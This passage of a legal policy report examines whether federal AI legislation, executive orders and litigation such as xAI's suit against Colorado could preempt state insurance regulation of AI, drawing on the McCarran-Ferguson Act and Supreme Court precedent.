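| Rating law against unfairly discriminatory rates | Stays, as a general law |
| Drift tests on a model that already sets premiums | Stay, because the model is in use |
| Colorado's duty to check for unfair discrimination by race | Mostly stays; testing before launch is less certain |
| Data checks and validation before an insurer launches its own model | Doubtful |
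| Rules on how vendors train models for insurers | Probably preempted |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identified the same difficulty for state AI laws in general, many of which mix duties on developers with duties on users or require risk assessments before a system goes live. The think tank found the clause far narrower than the 2025 moratorium but expected disputes about where development ends.

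The draft's definition of a model covers only values that a machine learning process has calculated from training data, so an insurer's traditional pricing formula might fall outside it. But the NAIC's August draft of its examination questions counts many such formulas as machine learning, and an insurer resisting a state's demand for pre-launch tests could cite the NAIC's draft against the regulators.

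The draft meets most of what the NAIC asked of Congress in 2025. It would not impose a moratorium on regulating the use of AI, and state insurance departments could still reject unfair rates. But it lacks the explicit carve-out the commissioners wanted, which would matter mainly for models that insurers or their vendors train.

Consumer and safety groups objected to the preemption clause for broader reasons. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that it would turn the current floor of state AI law into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Insurance Journal reported that a technology trade group praised the draft, while the advocacy group Public Citizen objected that it "does not address algorithmic discrimination". That omission matters less in insurance than it might elsewhere,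 because the draft preserves state laws on unfair discrimination.

### Narrower again in July, unclear in September

The sponsors introduced a narrower bill on 23 July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). It drops the general ban on state rules about model development. It would instead bar states from placing new disclosure, outside audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers that concern catastrophic risk. The bill limits "catastrophic risk" to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in ways such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

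An insurer that trains a driver score for its own use would be a developer under this bill. But the state could keep a rule about fair premiums, because such a rule has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The preemption section has no insurance clause, and adding one would make little difference. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed it as pending.

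In September, Reuters reported that Senators John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating a separate bill. It would make AI developers design against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), an account of the Reuters report. The senators had not published a text by then. The new duties would apply only to the most advanced models. If the preemption clause had the same limit, it would pose little threat to insurance departments, but a clause covering all AI laws would bring back the problems of 2025.

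### Do the states need a binding law?

Michael Conway, Colorado's insurance commissioner, thinks commissioners should write AI rules as well as defend their authority. During the NAIC's summer meeting in August 2026, he told S&P Global that a model law on AI was an important step toward preserving state regulation. If state insurance regulators do not write the rules, he said, "somebody else will fill that void" (Ross 2026, in *NAIC summer 2026*).

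Conway cited a legislative fight in Colorado as evidence. In 2026 the state passed a broad AI law that gave the attorney general authority over the use of AI. Legislators exempted insurance because a 2021 law had already put insurers' AI under the insurance commissioner. Insurers had resisted the 2021 law, but Conway said they were "exceptionally happy" to have it once the alternative was a second regulator they didn't know.

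This is good evidence that having its own AI rules helps a regulator in a state capitol, but it is only one case, told by the official whose authority it protected, and the rival was a state attorney general. It is less clear whether having such rules would help in Congress. The two 2026 House proposals distinguish building AI from using it, or catastrophic risks from ordinary ones, and neither makes an exception for industries that already have AI rules.

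A model law could leave the states more exposed to preemption than the bulletin does. The bulletin interprets general insurance statutes, and both House proposals spare general laws. A new statute written specifically for insurers' AI would lose that protection and would have to qualify as a rule about use instead. The Commerce Department could also add it to its list. But the states would gain a binding standard, which would address the complaint that the bulletin is too vague to enforce.

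Conway said other regulators also see a need to act, and pointed out that half the states have adopted the bulletin. That shows support for guidance, but state legislatures would also have to pass a model law, and the insurance legislators have already backed away from one.

New York Assemblymember Erik Dilan had sponsored an NCOIL model act to keep a human involved in insurance decisions, particularly claim denials. In March 2026 he put it on hold for lack of consensus and offered the April resolution instead, according to the minutes in NCOIL's *Joint State-Federal Relations & International Insurance Issues Committee Interim Committee Meeting* (2026). Paul Martin of NAMIC, the mutual insurers' group, called a resolution "the appropriate path" because the field was changing so fast. The American InsurTech Council also supported the resolution.

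The insurers have a point about timing. The commissioners' trial of their examination questions ran into trouble over what counts as AI, and a mistake in a statute takes longer to fix than one in a bulletin. But AI will probably keep changing, so insurers could raise the same objection every year. Colorado's insurers already work under a binding rule and, according to Conway, came to prefer it to the alternative.

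The White House may also contact legislators who do want to act. At the March meeting Jim Dunnigan, a Utah representative and NCOIL's treasurer, said Trump had called the sponsor of a Utah AI bill and some of the state's legislative leaders to stop it. The bill, which was not about insurance, failed. A model law on insurers' AI would have to pass through state legislatures too.

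## Could federal action override state insurance rules on AI?

Congress could override state insurance rules on AI with a law that clearly does so. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act, a general AI law that does not mention insurance would probably leave state rules on rates and claims in place. The president cannot override state rules by executive order, but federal lawyers can challenge some of them as unconstitutional. Rules aimed at racial disparities are the most vulnerable to such challenges.

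### Why Congress passed the Act

In 1869 the Supreme Court held that issuing an insurance policy was not commerce, which left insurance almost entirely to the states for the next 75 years. The Court reversed itself in 1944, holding in *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association* that an insurer doing business across state lines engages in interstate commerce, so federal antitrust law applied. According to the Congressional Research Service (2007), the decision caused "significant apprehension" about whether states could go on regulating insurers and taxing premiums.

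Congress passed the McCarran-Ferguson Act the following March. Its key clause is 15 U.S.C. 1012(b) in the U.S. Code (2023). Under that clause, courts may not read an act of Congress to "invalidate, impair, or supersede" a state law enacted "for the purpose of regulating the business of insurance", unless the federal act "specifically relates" to that business. Federal law normally prevails over conflicting state law. Here the state law prevails, which is why lawyers call the effect reverse preemption. It has three conditions:

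- The state enacted its law to regulate the business of insurance.
- The federal law would invalidate, impair or supersede the state law.
- The federal law does not specifically relate to the business of insurance.

In a footnote to its June 2025 letter, the NAIC applied the clause to the proposed ten-year moratorium. The officers reasoned that the moratorium was a general law, that it did not address insurance, and that it would "seemingly" invalidate, impair or supersede state laws on insurers' use of AI. If so, the moratorium would not apply to the business of insurance. They assumed the first condition was met, although much of the legal doubt concerns it.

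### What it means to impair a state law

The leading case on the second condition is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Humana Inc. v. Forsyth* (1999). Members of group health plans in Nevada had to pay 20% of their hospital charges, and their insurer had agreed to pay the rest. But the insurer had a secret discount at a hospital its parent company owned. In one illustration, the patient owed $1,000 of a $5,000 hospital charge, while the hospital billed the insurer only $550. The patients sued under RICO, a federal racketeering law that allows triple damages. The insurer argued that the Act barred the RICO suit because Nevada itself regulated insurance fraud.

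The Court ruled unanimously for the patients. It held that a general federal law can apply to insurers if it does not directly conflict with state regulation, frustrate a declared state policy or interfere with the state's administrative regime. The Court cited a brief from the NAIC, which had sided with the patients, for this test. It rejected both the view that Congress had left insurance regulation entirely to the states and the view that federal law applies whenever it does not directly conflict with state law.

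A moratorium would almost certainly fail that test. The Court explained that to "invalidate" a law ordinarily means to make it ineffective without replacing it, which the 2025 moratorium would have done to many state AI rules. A national standard that displaced state rules would "supersede" them.

The McCarran-Ferguson Act would probably not stop a federal law from applying to insurers if the law only added duties. For example, if Congress required every company that sets prices with AI to test for bias, an auto insurer could run the federal test and still file its rates with the state.

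### Which AI rules regulate the business of insurance?

Insurers also advertise, hire staff and buy software, and state rules on those activities may fall outside the Act. In *Union Labor Life Insurance Co. v. Pireno* (1982), the Supreme Court considered three factors in deciding whether a practice is part of the business of insurance:

- whether it transfers or spreads a policyholder's risk;
- whether it is an integral part of the relationship between insurer and policyholder;
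- whether it is confined to companies in the insurance industry.

No single factor is decisive. In *Pireno*, an insurer asked a committee of chiropractors whether treatments were necessary and fees reasonable, and the Court held that using the committee was not the business of insurance. An insurer that uses a vendor's AI system to process claims is in a fairly similar position.

But *Pireno* concerned a different part of the Act, which exempts the business of insurance from federal antitrust law. The Supreme Court reads antitrust exemptions narrowly. It read the reverse-preemption clause more broadly in *United States Department of Treasury v. Fabe* (1993), a dispute over who should be paid first when an Ohio insurer became insolvent. The federal government claimed priority under a general federal statute, but Ohio law put policyholders and ordinary creditors ahead of it. The Court held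 that the clause protects a state law if its aim is to manage or control the business of insurance, and that paying policyholders what they are owed is part of that business. Ohio's priority for policyholders therefore survived, but its priority for ordinary creditors did not. A court could likewise protect some of a state's AI rules from preemption and not others.

The law firm Eversheds Sutherland applied the *Pireno* factors to AI in *Trump's AI Order and McCarran Ferguson*, published on JD Supra. It treated rating, underwriting and claims as core protected activities, and warned that marketing, fraud detection, procurement and corporate governance might not be protected. The firm based much of this division on antitrust cases, so its analysis probably understates how far *Fabe* protects state law.

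The table considers how a general federal ban on state AI regulation would affect four kinds of state rule. No court appears to have ruled on any of the four, so the results are inferences from *Pireno* and *Fabe*.

| State rule | *Pireno* factors | Purpose under *Fabe* | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating law applied to a pricing model | Meets all three | Controls what insurers charge for risk | Protected |
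| Fair-claims law applied to software that sorts claims | Mixed, especially if a vendor does the sorting | Makes insurers honor their policies | Probably protected |
| Limits on AI-targeted marketing of policies | Weak on risk spreading | Strong if the rule prevents misleading or unfair sales | Uncertain |
| Direct regulation of outside data vendors | Weak, because vendors are not insurers | Arguable if limited to data for rates and underwriting | Least certain |

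State marketing rules have a better chance of surviving federal preemption than the antitrust cases suggest. The Nevada insurance statute in *Humana* covered false advertising, and the U.S. Supreme Court treated the whole statute as insurance regulation. A rule against chatbots that misdescribe a policy is similar to that statute, but a rule on how any company may buy online advertising is much less so, even if some of the buyers are insurers.

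The wording of a state's rule on vendors could matter a great deal. If the state requires a data company to register and open its models to inspection, the company can argue that it sells software and insures no one. The state would have a stronger legal position if it barred insurers from setting rates with any model that examiners cannot inspect, because the legal duty would then fall on the insurer. Regulators drafting the vendor framework that the NAIC released for comment in November 2026 must choose one of these approaches or combine them.

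### Is a bulletin a law?

The Act protects a "law enacted by any State". Commissioners issue bulletins without a legislative vote, so a bulletin may not qualify. No court appears to have ruled on the NAIC's model bulletin. According to a lawyers' article reposted by the blog Clean Up City of St. Augustine (2009), some appeals courts have defined "law" narrowly in this clause, which would count against the states.

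The bulletin alone is probably not protected from federal preemption, but the statutes it interprets probably are. This would matter little in a case about rates, because the state could enforce its rating law without relying on the bulletin. The bulletin's provision for a written AIS Program is more vulnerable, because the older statutes do not mention such a program.

Colorado's insurance regulation is easier to defend as a law because it is binding and a 2021 statute required the state's insurance division to write it. A model law enacted by a legislature would be easier still to defend. The NAIC therefore faces a tradeoff, because a statute specific to AI could lose the protection that this year's House proposals give to general laws but would have a much stronger claim to reverse preemption than a bulletin has.

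### Why the commissioners still want a carve-out

The McCarran-Ferguson Act is an ordinary statute, and one Congress cannot bind a later one. A later law could state that it applies to insurers despite the Act, or deal specifically with insurance and so fall within the Act's exception.

The exception can apply even if Congress does not say it is overriding state law. In *Barnett Bank v. Nelson* (1996), reproduced in Open Casebook's *Public Enforcement*, a federal statute let national banks sell insurance in small towns, but a Florida statute forbade it. The Supreme Court held that the federal statute specifically related to insurance, so the bank could sell it. A federal AI law that listed insurance underwriting among the uses it covered might meet the same test, even if Congress had barely considered state commissioners.

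Congress has also used its power over insurance deliberately. It once gave states a deadline to create uniform and reciprocal licensing for people who sell insurance, or lose authority over that licensing, according to *What Trump Order Limiting State AI Regs Means For Insurers* (Birrane, 2025). Kathleen Birrane, a former Maryland insurance commissioner and the main author of the model bulletin, thinks Congress is "hardly likely" to dismantle the Act, but sees that possibility as a bigger concern for insurance regulators than the president's order.

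An express carve-out would offer more certainty than the Act. It could cover marketing rules, vendor rules and bulletins without a lawsuit over each, and it would show that Congress meant to leave them alone. But if Congress exempted only rating laws from a moratorium, a challenger could argue that the moratorium specifically related to insurance and therefore overrode every other insurance rule on AI. A carve-out for all state regulation of insurers' AI would avoid this problem.

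The Act could still help states where Congress provides no carve-out. The June 2026 House draft does not address insurers, so a state could invoke reverse preemption to defend its rules on testing a model before launch.

### What the executive branch can do alone

*Dec. 2025 Executive Order on AI and Implications for State Insurance Regulation* (2026), a presentation by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which state insurance legislators published, concludes that Executive Order 14365 "does not (and cannot) preempt state law". Preemption has to start with Congress, and agencies can displace state law only with power Congress has given them.

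Lawyers disagree about whether the McCarran-Ferguson Act applies to the executive order. Birrane argues that state insurance laws reverse preempt the order itself. *AI Executive Order Calls for Changes*, an article by another law firm, Carlton Fields, points out that the Act's reverse-preemption clause covers an "Act of Congress", and an executive order is not one. Carlton Fields' reading fits the text better, but the disagreement matters little because the order cannot preempt state law anyway. The clause would matter more if an agency issued a binding rule, because the agency would be relying on an act of Congress. A state could then argue that the clause forbids reading that act to authorize a rule that conflicts with its insurance laws.

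A proviso in the same clause also limits the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) by applying its founding statute to insurance only "to the extent that such business is not regulated by State Law". In a state that reviews auto rates, an FTC statement about AI models' "truthful outputs" would have little effect on a driver's premium. Sullivan & Cromwell sees minimal risk to insurance regulation from the order's instructions to the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission.

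The order also directs the Justice Department's task force to sue states whose AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. Courts can strike down a state law that burdens interstate trade too heavily, even if Congress has passed nothing on the subject. But Congress can lift that limit, and the Supreme Court held in *Western & Southern Life Insurance Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1981) that the McCarran-Ferguson Act "removed all Commerce Clause limitations" on state power to regulate and tax the business of insurance. This rules out such suits against a rating law. A data vendor might still sue on these grounds if a court decided that a vendor rule was not insurance regulation.

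Withholding grants is a more practical way for the federal government to put pressure on states. A state that loses a grant because of its AI rules keeps the rules, so it would struggle to show that anyone had invalidated or impaired them. Sullivan & Cromwell expects funding to be a key federal tool, although the Commerce Department had still not published its list of "onerous" laws by 16 July 2026. Commissioners have limited control over such a dispute, because broadband grants matter to governors and legislators, who could decide that an insurance rule is not worth losing them.

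The Act also does not protect against claims under the Constitution's guarantees of individual rights, such as equal protection and free speech. The federal government has already brought an equal-protection claim against a Colorado AI law.

### xAI's lawsuit against Colorado

On 9 April 2026 xAI, which develops the Grok language model, sued Colorado's attorney general in federal court to block SB 24-205. This 2024 law required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law covered insurance along with housing, jobs and credit. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection.

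The United States joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law on 24 April, without waiting for the Commerce Department's overdue list, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department objected that the law requires companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race and sex but exempts some discrimination meant to advance diversity. In its view, companies could comply only by adjusting their AI systems to account for race or sex, which would make the law itself discriminatory. Its complaint relies on equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

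No judge has ruled on that theory. On 27 April the court approved an enforcement freeze that all sides had accepted. It bars the attorney general from investigating or taking enforcement action under the 2024 law, or a replacement passed in the same session, over anything that happens up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI does not have to make that request until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules.

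Colorado then replaced the law with SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (Holland & Knight, 2026). It mainly requires companies to notify people and, after an unfavorable decision, explain the technology's role and let them correct wrong data (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The state's rules were still in draft in late October, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a grace period of at least a year (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The court docket showed no injunction request by mid-November, so a ruling before 2027 is unlikely.

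Colorado rewrote the law and removed much of what the Justice Department had attacked. The new law covers decisions about insurance pricing and claims, according to the Colorado General Assembly's text, but Holland & Knight says insurers subject to the 2021 insurance statute count as compliant. Colorado's separate insurance rule still requires insurers to look for unfair racial discrimination and remedy it, so it is now closer to what the Justice Department objected to than the rewritten law is. Sullivan & Cromwell warns that insurance rules requiring companies to prevent discriminatory effects could face similar challenges.

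The equal-protection argument is harder to apply to insurance. Suppose a driver score uses purchased shopping data and produces higher premiums for Black drivers. If the data do not help predict crashes, the insurer can drop them for everyone, and no driver gets a different price because of race. If the data do predict crashes and the state still demands smaller differences between racial groups, the federal government's objection is much stronger. Colorado's rule will be easier to defend if the state applies it only to differences that risk does not explain. Even then, a challenger could object that the insurer has to sort its customers by race to test for those differences.

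A ruling for xAI would not directly strike down the insurance rule, because the case concerns a different statute and the defendant is the attorney general. The federal government joined the case under a provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that lets it intervene in an equal-protection suit someone else has started. It could challenge the insurance rule the same way only if an insurer or another company sued first. The task force could instead try to sue the state directly.
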